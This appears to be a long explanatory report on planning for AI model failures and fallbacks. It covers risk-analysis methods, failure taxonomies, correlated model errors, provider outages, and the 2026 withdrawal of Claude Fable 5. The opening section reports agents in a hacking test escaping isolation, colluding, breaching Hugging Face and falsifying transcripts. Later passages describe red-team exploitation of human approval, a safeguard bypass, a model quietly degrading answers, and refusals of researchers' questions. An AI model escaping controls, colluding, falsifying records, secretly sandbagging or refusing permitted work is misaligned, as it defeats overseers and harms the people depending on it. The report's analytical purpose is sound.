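The unauthorised messages on OpenAI's package service were part of a larger failure. During tests of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

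Monitoring for downtime would not have revealed the intrusion, because OpenAI's products kept working normally. In late May, an internal team had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet without permission. The alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The records were also not fully reliable, as METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

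OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the model most responsible, but it could not reverse the exposure of data that agents had copied. Switching to a different model might not have been safe, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset too. A deployer that responds to misconduct by switching to another model from the same provider should check whether the replacement behaves the same way.

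METR's account has gaps. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of 7 to 13 July. They delegated much of the analysis of more than a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The incident is also poor evidence of how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use, because it happened in a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

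### Failure modes and effects analysis

Engineers have several methods for listing failures before they happen. In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), a team goes through a system part by part and records how each part could fail, what would follow, and how anyone would notice. It then ranks each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, with 10 the worst. Multiplying the ranks gives the *risk priority number*:

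risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Suppose a hospital team examines the AI model that drafts its discharge letters. The team rates a complete outage 6 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 2 for detection, because staff would notice within minutes, which gives a score of 6 × 5 × 2 = 60. A wrong dose in a fluent letter gets 7 × 3 × 9 = 189. The wrong dose scores more than three times as high, although the team expects it less often, because it is so hard to detect. The method is useful for AI systems mainly because it counts detection.

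The number can still mislead because the ranks are ordinal, so a 6 is worse than a 3 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose outages happen ten times a year and cost £10,000 each, while wrong doses happen once in ten years and cost £20,000 each. Staff fail to catch 10% of outages and 90% of wrong doses in time to avoid the cost. The average yearly cost is then £10,000 for outages (10 × £10,000 × 0.1) and £1,800 for wrong doses (0.1 × £20,000 × 0.9). These figures fit the same ranks, but now outages cost more than five times as much as wrong doses.

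A failure ranked 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection also scores 60. It might be a rare error that kills a patient, but a team working down the list by score would treat it as no more urgent than the outage. The team would do better to start with the most severe failures, whatever their score, and to replace the ranks with estimated frequencies and costs where it has them.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

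FMEA examines parts one at a time, so it can miss dangers that arise from how they interact. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set it aside for that reason. One of the methods they chose instead was *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Controllers give commands and receive feedback, and an accident can follow if a command is wrong, late or missing. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code, then applied STPA to it.

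The analysis takes four steps:

1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Carlucci and colleagues listed six losses, including loss of human control over the company's own code, and eight hazards.
2. Draw the control structure. In their model a safety and security team, the software engineers and the AI agent are all controllers, and the company's code is what they ultimately control.
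3. Ask how each command could become unsafe. Someone might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

Their main example is a command to shut down the agent that comes after the agent has already produced something harmful. The safety team may have made the right decision but lost time in an approval procedure, or the warning may have sat in a queue. An FMEA could easily leave out both cases because no component has broken. Public documents suggest that a human reviewer sees a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends, by which time the company may already have merged the agent's code. OpenAI's experience fits the same pattern, since the people who handled the July outage did not learn the significance of what staff saw in May.

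One of the eight hazards is that a company may build other systems around the AI in a way that prevents a safe rollback or shutdown. The study also used a related method, which looks at variation in everyday work, and identified a risk in changing models. Monitoring that staff have tuned to one model may work poorly for its replacement, so a switch could weaken detection when the company knows least about how the new model behaves.

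A planner cannot learn from STPA what to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank the dangers because estimating likelihood requires operating data that AI companies do not publish. They note that other analysts could plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They used a language model to generate some of the causes, and they advise readers to treat the results as candidates, not a complete list.

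### Catalogues of failures

Both methods depend on what a team can imagine, so a list of known failures helps by suggesting ones the team might miss. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published in April 2025, came from an FMEA of existing and expected agent systems, based largely on interviews and imagined attacks. Microsoft revised the list in June 2026, after its *red team* (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had spent a year testing agents in use. The tests confirmed some predictions, disproved others and led to seven new categories. In one, material from early in a long session skews later steps, though no single step looks wrong.

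The red team exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. People who receive too many requests start approving them out of habit, and testers could also split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. This matters for contingency planning because many planners would name human approval as their safeguard against a misbehaving agent. However, Microsoft describes how often this worked only in words such as "very high frequency", and the success of skilled attackers doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use.

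*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in systems where several AI agents share a task. An early version covered more than 200 traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did, from seven software frameworks. It attributed 42% of failures to how people had specified the system and 37% to agents working at cross purposes. Most of the rest were failures to check the result.

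The study has since grown to more than 1,600 traces and now lists 14 failure modes. The researchers built the list from 150 traces, and human annotators agreed closely on how to label them, with a kappa of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the full set, and such labels are less dependable. In *MAESTRO* (2026), AI judges given the same output sometimes disagreed about why a run had failed. Failed runs also often finished without an error message.

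A fault can be common without causing failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that agents using one model, Gemini 3 Flash, repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. A deployer that triggered its fallback whenever an agent repeated a step would mostly interrupt runs that were going to succeed, unless most runs failed.

Small samples usually reveal the common kinds of failure but can miss rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs contained all the broader categories but only 81% of the specific types, and finding 99% of the types took 2,000 runs. A rare type can still matter to a large service. If a failure never appears in 150 runs, it could plausibly occur in up to 2% of runs, or up to 200 times a day in a service that handles 10,000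 requests a day.

### What incident databases can show

Public databases of AI incidents draw mainly on press reports and submissions from the public. They can show that a failure is possible, roughly how it unfolded, and the minimum number of times it has happened. Researchers cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody records how often the same systems ran without trouble. Forty incidents in a year could come from a million uses or a billion. If the count doubles the next year, the systems may have become less reliable, but people may also have used them twice as much, or journalists may have paid more attention.

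Comparisons between kinds of failure are also unreliable, because people report only the failures they notice. Suppose a database contains 40 outages and 10 silent errors. If it captures 80% of outages and 5% of silent errors, the true numbers are 50 and 200, so silent errors are four times as common as outages even though the database lists fewer of them. Many silent failures become public only if a provider decides to explain them, and Anthropic said it does not usually share as much technical detail as it did in 2025.

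Planners also need details that news reports seldom contain. METR wants investigators of agent incidents to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, and whether the planned remedy would address the root cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so few incidents are likely to get one.

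The bank can use incident databases to choose which failures to plan for and rehearse, but it needs its own data to estimate how often they occur. It could manually check a random sample of 1,000 payments that the AI model passed. If 3 should have been flagged, the estimated error rate is 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. While the old rules-based program still exists, the bank can also run it on the same payments and compare the results.

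## Backup systems that fail together

A bank that relies on one AI provider can sign a contract with a second so it can still check payments when the first goes down. The benefit depends on how often both are down at once, which a planner cannot work out from each provider's reliability alone.

### What a second service buys

Suppose each of two services is down 1% of the time, or 87.6 hours a year. If their failures are independent, meaning that one being down doesn't change the chance that the other is, both are down at once 1% of 1% of the time, which is 0.01%, or about 0.9 hours a year.

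A shared cause removes most of this gain. Nuclear safety engineers developed a simple way to estimate the effect in the 1970s, called the *beta-factor model*. Beta (β) is the share of each service's failures that come from a cause which takes down the other service too. If Q is the share of time that each service is down, and shared failures last as long as other failures, then:

time both are down = ((1 − β) × Q)² + β × Q

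If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, both systems are down 0.009² + 0.001 of the time, or about 0.11%, which is 9.5 hours a year. The first term is the chance that two separate failures overlap, and the second is the time lost to shared causes. Shared causes account for 8.8 of those hours.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Hours a year with no service, two services | Three services |
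|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 44.0 | 43.8 |

Once a tenth of failures are shared, adding a third service cuts total downtime by only 42 minutes a year. Lowering the shared portion from 10% to 5% would cut it by 4.3 hours without adding a service.

The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause takes down every service at once, when a real one may affect only some. Beta is also hard to estimate from experience. If each provider has five outages a year and a tenth are shared, a joint outage happens once every two years on average. A firm using both providers would have about a 60% chance of seeing none in its first year, and could easily conclude that they failed independently. Planners therefore have to look for shared causes directly. Some are physical, like the tsunami that flooded backup generators at Fukushima in 2011, but others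 are in software, in suppliers' suppliers, or in the way people react to a failure.

### Programs written by separate teams

Every copy of a program contains the same faults, so a second server running the same software will mishandle the same inputs. *N-version programming*, first proposed in 1978, tries to solve this by having several teams write the program separately from one specification. All the versions run at once, and the system takes the majority answer. With three versions, two correct ones can outvote a mistake in the third (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026), but the scheme works only if the teams make different mistakes.

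In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, working independently from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs, and more than one version failed on 1,255 of them. This was far more than independent failures would produce, and they concluded that the assumption of independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" (quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog).

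Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the individual versions as extremely reliable. When they traced the failures, they found that some programmers had made equivalent errors in the harder parts of the problem, while others had made quite different errors that caused failures on the same unusual inputs. Keeping the programmers apart could not prevent this, because they all faced the same difficulties in the task.

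Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it and wrote that it had tested only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent. The experiment also covered only one program. Separate versions can still be useful, since two versions can fail together much less often than either fails alone. But engineers cannot calculate the joint failure rate by multiplying the separate rates.

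Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption that redundant versions of a program fail independently at the reliability that life-critical software needs. Testers would have to run the software for about 114,000 years, on average, to see one failure of a kind that happens once in a billion hours.

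Cost used to limit the method to safety-critical systems, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have started generating many versions again. If the same model writes all of them, though, they may be more like 27 attempts by one programmer than the work of 27 programmers.

### When AI models make the same mistake

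A backup model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the model it replaces. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of models on multiple-choice questions and counted how often both chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Counting only joint errors matters because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

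One dataset covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. The other dataset covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with nine wrong options. Average agreement there was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on the first dataset the difference was only about 2 percentage points after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5 points if one model in a pair was more accurate by one standard deviation (a typical gap between models). The best models are the obvious candidates for a backup, but they are also the most likely to share the main model's mistakes. Models may also have hidden connections. One model from Google and one from Writer, a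 smaller company, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

Some of this agreement comes from bad questions, so measured agreement somewhat overstates how often the models make the same real errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined more than 12,000 problems and found 160 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer because the test itself was flawed.

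*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) also found correlated errors. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too, so correlated errors may not explain the whole shortfall. But they must explain a lot of it, because if 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

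These figures come from exam questions, so the bank can't use them to work out how often two models would miss the same suspicious payment. Suppose each model misses 2% of suspicious payments. If the misses are independent, both models miss 0.04%. If the second model misses a third of the payments that the first misses, both miss 0.67%, nearly 17 times as many. The bank can measure that fraction by testing the second model on suspicious payments that the first wrongly passed, but can't work it out from the second model's overall accuracy.

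### One update, one cloud region

Services that look separate can also depend on the same software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon program, which made Windows computers crash each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But these included computers used at check-in desks, in hospitals and in banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

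CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. A standby computer gave no protection if it also ran Falcon. Some customers had deliberately stayed one version behind on the main program so that others would encounter any new faults first. That did not protect them either, because this kind of update went to both old and new versions.

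A cloud region can have the same effect. Early on 20 October 2025, a fault in northern Virginia cut off many of the services that Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs for other companies. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours, and Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received more than 17 million.

Amazon traced the failure to a system built for redundancy. Three copies of a program, each in a separate group of data centres, kept the internet addresses of a database service up to date. One copy ran late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that list. Other software could no longer find the database, even though it was intact.

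AI providers' services can also share a point of failure. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible change to one internal service at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT, Codex (its programming tool) and its API, the connection through which other companies' software uses its models. A deployer whose staff planned to use ChatGPT by hand if the API failed would have lost both. Two days earlier, OpenAI had lost traffic in one region after maintenance went wrong at an infrastructure provider. Service recovered, but the provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second disruption. The episode lasted nearly seven hours (OpenAI, 2026).

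### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Grok, made by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), were all failing at once. Walker (2026) wrote that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to go down together.

Claude's errors appeared first, in the log reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Grok went down about four minutes later, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). OpenAI's problems started more than an hour after that. The table combines these accounts with Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

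| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:26 | Anthropic reports errors on several Claude models |
| 6:30 | Grok goes down |
| 6:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 7:43 | A routing error begins at OpenAI |
| 7:58 | OpenAI opens an incident for ChatGPT and Codex |
| 8:17 | OpenAI puts in a fix for the routing error; a further spell of errors follows |
| 8:25 | Anthropic says only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are still affected |
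| 9:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 9:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| About 10:05 | SpaceXAI reports that it has fixed Grok |

Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT's outage, its highest count for the service in over a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. The programming tool Cursor uses models from several companies but still had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude. Some people also complained about Google's Gemini, though Google never confirmed a general outage.

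The companies said little about the causes. SpaceXAI said its Memphis computing centre had suffered an outage and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them or giving a reason. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue and, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, did not identify a cause shared with the others. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro its services were running normally.

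The theory that Claude and Grok failed for the same reason is plausible but unproven. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic had agreed in the spring to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. But Anthropic also uses other companies' infrastructure, and neither it nor SpaceXAI has confirmed that the Memphis outage affected Claude.

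Some people on the social network X suggested that users of Claude and Grok then moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits, but OpenAI's explanation does not require extra users. On 14 July, a routing change by OpenAI had overloaded part of ChatGPT for about 40 minutes by sending normal traffic to too few servers. During an earlier ChatGPT outage, Claude and Gemini saw only minor rises in traffic and mostly stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because two services rather than one had failed on 3 September.

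Unrelated outages at different providers can coincide more often than one might expect. OpenAI's own reports describe disruptions on 14, 19, 23 and 25 July, and Claude was down for more than three hours on 24 August. Suppose each of three providers has five independent outages a month, each lasting three hours. If the outages fall at random times, all three providers will be down together about once every 13 years. If the outages all fall within the same ten busy hours of the day, this will happen about once every two years. Busy hours are in a sense a shared cause, because heavy use and engineers' changes both tend to come during the working day.

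Whatever the cause, the choice of backup made a large difference to deployers that morning. A firm that used Claude with Grok as its backup would have had trouble with both for about 2 hours and 45 minutes. With ChatGPT as its backup, it could have worked normally for more than an hour before ChatGPT also began to fail.

### Overload by displaced demand

A backup can also fail because the first failure overloads it. Suppose supplier A carries 60 units of demand, and supplier B carries 40 and can carry at most 48. If A fails and all its customers switch to B, demand on B rises to 100 units, and B has room for only 8 of the 60 new ones. If B serves requests first come, first served, its original customers may lose service too, although nothing was wrong with B.

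Unmet demand can exceed 52 units because software often repeats failed requests. If each of the 52 failed units is retried twice, B receives 104 units on top of the original 100. It may also spend capacity on requests whose senders have stopped waiting, and so complete fewer than 48 units. On 4 February 2026, a brief loss of database capacity at OpenAI led its internal services to repeat requests, and the extra traffic helped keep some users out of ChatGPT for nearly an hour. In the AWS outage, the database was reachable again after about three hours, but the system that managed Amazon's servers then had such a backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them. Engineers had to hold back new requests so that it could catch up.

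The AI search engine Perplexity may have been overloaded because a rival failed. It ran out of capacity after a surge in requests while ChatGPT was down in June 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024). Claude failed that morning too, apparently with a different kind of error.

A rehearsal can miss this problem. If one customer with a single unit of demand tests its switch from A to B, B carries 41 units and the test succeeds. All of A's customers could pass that test in different weeks, but almost all of them would fail if A went down and they switched all at once. A customer that needs B in an emergency has to pay for reserved capacity, or at least find out whom B would serve first. Software can help by waiting longer between repeated requests, and B can protect its existing customers by refusing new work early.

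Covering for a failed supplier takes less spare capacity when there are more suppliers. If two suppliers share 100 units equally, each needs capacity for all 100 to cover for the other, so together they must build 200. If five suppliers handle 20 units each, the other four can split the work of one that fails, so each needs capacity for only 25, or 125 in total. This works only if no more than one supplier fails at a time and its customers spread evenly across the others, but many customers may pick the same second choice.

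### What diversity costs

With the figures used earlier, a second provider reduces the bank's time without service from 87.6 hours a year to 9.5. If it costs £50,000 a year, it pays for itself when an hour without service costs the bank more than about £640. A third provider at the same price saves only another 0.7 hours a year, so an hour without service would have to cost more than about £71,000. If the bank could instead halve the share of common failures for the same money, perhaps by moving its backup to a different cloud or giving it separate login systems, the threshold would be about £12,000.

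Besides the contract, the bank must pay staff to adapt their instructions and tests to a second model and keep them current. It also needs a component to detect a failure and redirect the work, and that component is a new single point of failure. If it is down 0.1% of the time, it adds 8.8 hours a year without service and nearly doubles the total. More parts also mean more untested interactions, as Amazon found with its three copies of one program.

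A second provider is a second place from which data can leak, with its own passwords, software and staff. If the backup has weaker controls, an attacker who can knock out the main service can force the bank's payments through the backup. But using the same product everywhere lets one flaw expose everything, so neither arrangement is always safer. A backup should at least meet the same security standard as the main service before it handles real payments.

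The kind of diversity matters more than the number of suppliers. The same model on another company's cloud will make the same mistakes. A different model on the same cloud may catch some of them but will fail whenever the cloud does. The bank's old rules-based program shares neither the model nor the provider, though it could still fail if it needs the same database or login system as the AI.

Customers can check some of these connections themselves, such as their cloud region and the security software on their own machines. They are much less likely to learn where a provider rents its computers or how it would ration capacity. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro after the September outages that firms cannot assess their exposure when several providers fail together without a clear explanation. Until providers disclose more, a firm that assumes a beta of zero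 for two large AI services is making the most optimistic guess possible.

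## Switching to another AI model

A bank that loses the AI model it uses to check payments can replace it with an earlier version, a weaker model from the same provider, another provider's model, a model run on the bank's own computers, or a program with fixed rules. These options differ in how much preparation they need, how much quality the bank gives up, and which ways of losing the original model they protect against.

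### What can take a model's place

Switching to an earlier version of the same model is usually easiest. The bank has already used it, so the bank's instructions, tests and permissions should still work, and the switch may only require changing the model name in its software. However, the bank loses any improvements made since that version, and because providers retire old versions, it may not be able to go back to the one it wants.

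A weaker model from the same provider is covered by the same contract and uses the same login system. Staff still have to check the instructions, because a weaker model may need steps spelled out that the stronger one could infer. It will often do routine work about as well as the stronger model, with the largest drop in quality on long or unusual cases.

Switching to a rival's model takes more work. The bank has to adapt its instructions and tests, set up a second account with enough capacity, and have legal permission to send customers' data there. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) suggests that buying the same model from another host could avoid some of the extra testing.

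To run a model itself, the bank needs an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the learned numbers that make it work so that anyone can download a copy. The bank must also buy or rent suitable computers and employ people who can run them, but no provider can switch off the bank's copy.

The best open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones. Researchers often express the gap as a lag, the number of months an open model takes to match a closed model's earlier score. To estimate how much quality it would lose by switching, the bank also has to know how fast models are improving at its own task. Suppose the best closed model's error rate on suspicious payments halves every year. An open model six months behind would then make about 41% more errors (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41), and one a year behind would make twice as many. The difference would be larger if the bank could only afford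 computers for a smaller open model.

A rule-based program is the lowest-quality fallback but the easiest to predict. In an example from Thoughtworks, a website's AI search fails, so the site goes back to matching keywords and tells users that the advanced feature is offline. Fixed rules can flag any payment above £10,000 to a new account, but they cannot judge whether an invoice makes sense.

The right choice depends on why the main model has gone:

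| Replacement | Provider withdraws the main model | Provider's whole service fails | Customer may no longer use the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Works if the provider keeps it running | Fails too | No use |
| Weaker model, same provider | Works | Fails too | No use |
| Same model, another host | Usually fails too | Often works | No use |
| Rival's model | Works | Works unless the two share a cause of failure | Works |
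| Open-weight model run locally | Works | Works | Works if another developer made it |
| Rule-based program | Works | Works | Works |

### Preparing the switch

General test scores are a poor guide to how well a replacement will do a particular job, so the bank should test it on past payments already known to be fraudulent or legitimate. It should count false alarms as well as missed frauds. Suppose the main model flags 100 payments a day and staff can check 150. If the replacement flags 300, the backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 3,150 after three weeks. Even if the replacement catches every fraud, the bank may be unable to use it for more than a few days without extra staff.

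A replacement model that looks almost as good on single questions could fail far more often when an AI agent carries out a long task, because small differences in quality compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes a 50-step task 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 98% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time.

A model that replaces an AI agent needs permission to use the same software and a record of what the first agent had finished. If the main model becomes unavailable after ordering supplies but before recording the order, its replacement may order them again. The deployer should keep the record on its own systems, because it may lose access to anything the provider stores.

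Someone also has to decide whether the switch happens automatically. Automatic switching keeps the service running, but if nobody tells users, the service gets worse without their knowing. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the technical documentation disclosed that the model would weaken its answers without notice if it detected work on developing advanced AI models. Developers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make every such fallback visible, according to *Grounded*.

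### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same new model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic withdrew both products three days later.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told US officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had found a way round the safeguards. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21pm, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).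 The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States or employed by Anthropic.

The law firm Steptoe explains that under US export rules, giving a foreign national access in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. By 9:59pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, software that called either model received an error message pointing to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

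Using another host would have spared customers most of Anthropic's technical faults in 2025, but it did not help this time. Amazon's cloud removed both models in every region at Anthropic's request, according to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The government cited national security. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Media reports collected by Nolan (2026) also mention fears of cyberattacks and of unauthorised access from China. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

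Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws in Anthropic's tests. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted.

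On 26 June the government let a limited set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had added a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

Customers got back a slightly different product, because the classifier also stops more harmless coding requests. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, said Fable 5's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many tasks now went to Opus 4.8. Nobody has independently verified those figures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. A deployer should still repeat its tests before returning to a restored model.

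### What customers lost

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work stopped partway through and that companies rushed to bring in rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government, saying it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems. Neither report estimates the money or time lost.

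The losses could have been large for a firm in the middle of a big project. In early testing, the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand. But Anthropic chose that example to promote the model, and the fair comparison in June was with Opus 4.8 rather than with manual work.

Some organisations had a better fallback than others. The security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco kept access to an earlier model, Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic had invited the EU's cybersecurity agency into the programme, but the agency learned that it would not get access. Analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost Mythos 5 but may have been able to use earlier versions under older arrangements,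 according to one person quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A multinational firm that relies on an older model should therefore find out which of its offices could still use it under an export order.

The substitute, Opus 4.8, also had faults. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 12 minutes of extra errors on 12 June. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) reports that about one request in ten failed for nearly two hours on 16 June, at first across all Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models and then only on Opus 4.8. Users displaced from Fable 5 may have added to the load, but Anthropic gave no cause, and Claude had also had a major disruption on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 existed.

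The episode was an easy test for most deployers because Fable 5 was only three days old. Few firms could have dismantled their previous setups in that time, and those that had used Opus 4.8 the week before still had working instructions for it. Even after its return, Fable 5 levelled off at 11% of US firms' spending on Anthropic's tools, as customers gave routine work to cheaper models. The 11% figure comes from the payments group Ramp, as reported in 24tv.ua's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*. Withdrawing a model after two years of use would be a much harder test, because by then many deployers would have deleted the old instructions and reassigned the staff who wrote them.

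### The Pentagon's slower switch

The US Defense Department gave itself far longer to stop using Anthropic's products than Fable 5's users had, which was less than five hours. The dispute began in February 2026 over Anthropic's limits on the department's use of Claude. On 3 March the defense secretary barred the company's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department set itself a deadline of 30 September, 211 days after the ban, to end all use, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026).

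The department was removing Anthropic entirely as a supplier, so it could not fall back on one of the company's older or weaker models. Its case for the removal rested partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and it feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths. A rival's model with similar limits could refuse the same tasks, so the department had to test what each candidate would refuse to do as well as what it could do.

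Finding every use of a supplier's products can take longer than choosing a replacement. A contractor may use Claude directly or through a purchased program whose vendor doesn't disclose that it calls Claude. The department had asked some contractors to certify that they did not use Anthropic's products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to identify both direct and indirect use and to check carefully what they are certifying.

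The NSA, part of the Defense Department, was still using Mythos 5 in June, more than three months after the ban. It may have had an exemption, or it may have found nothing else as good at discovering weaknesses in its networks. Either way, it lost the model because of the export order, not the phase-out.

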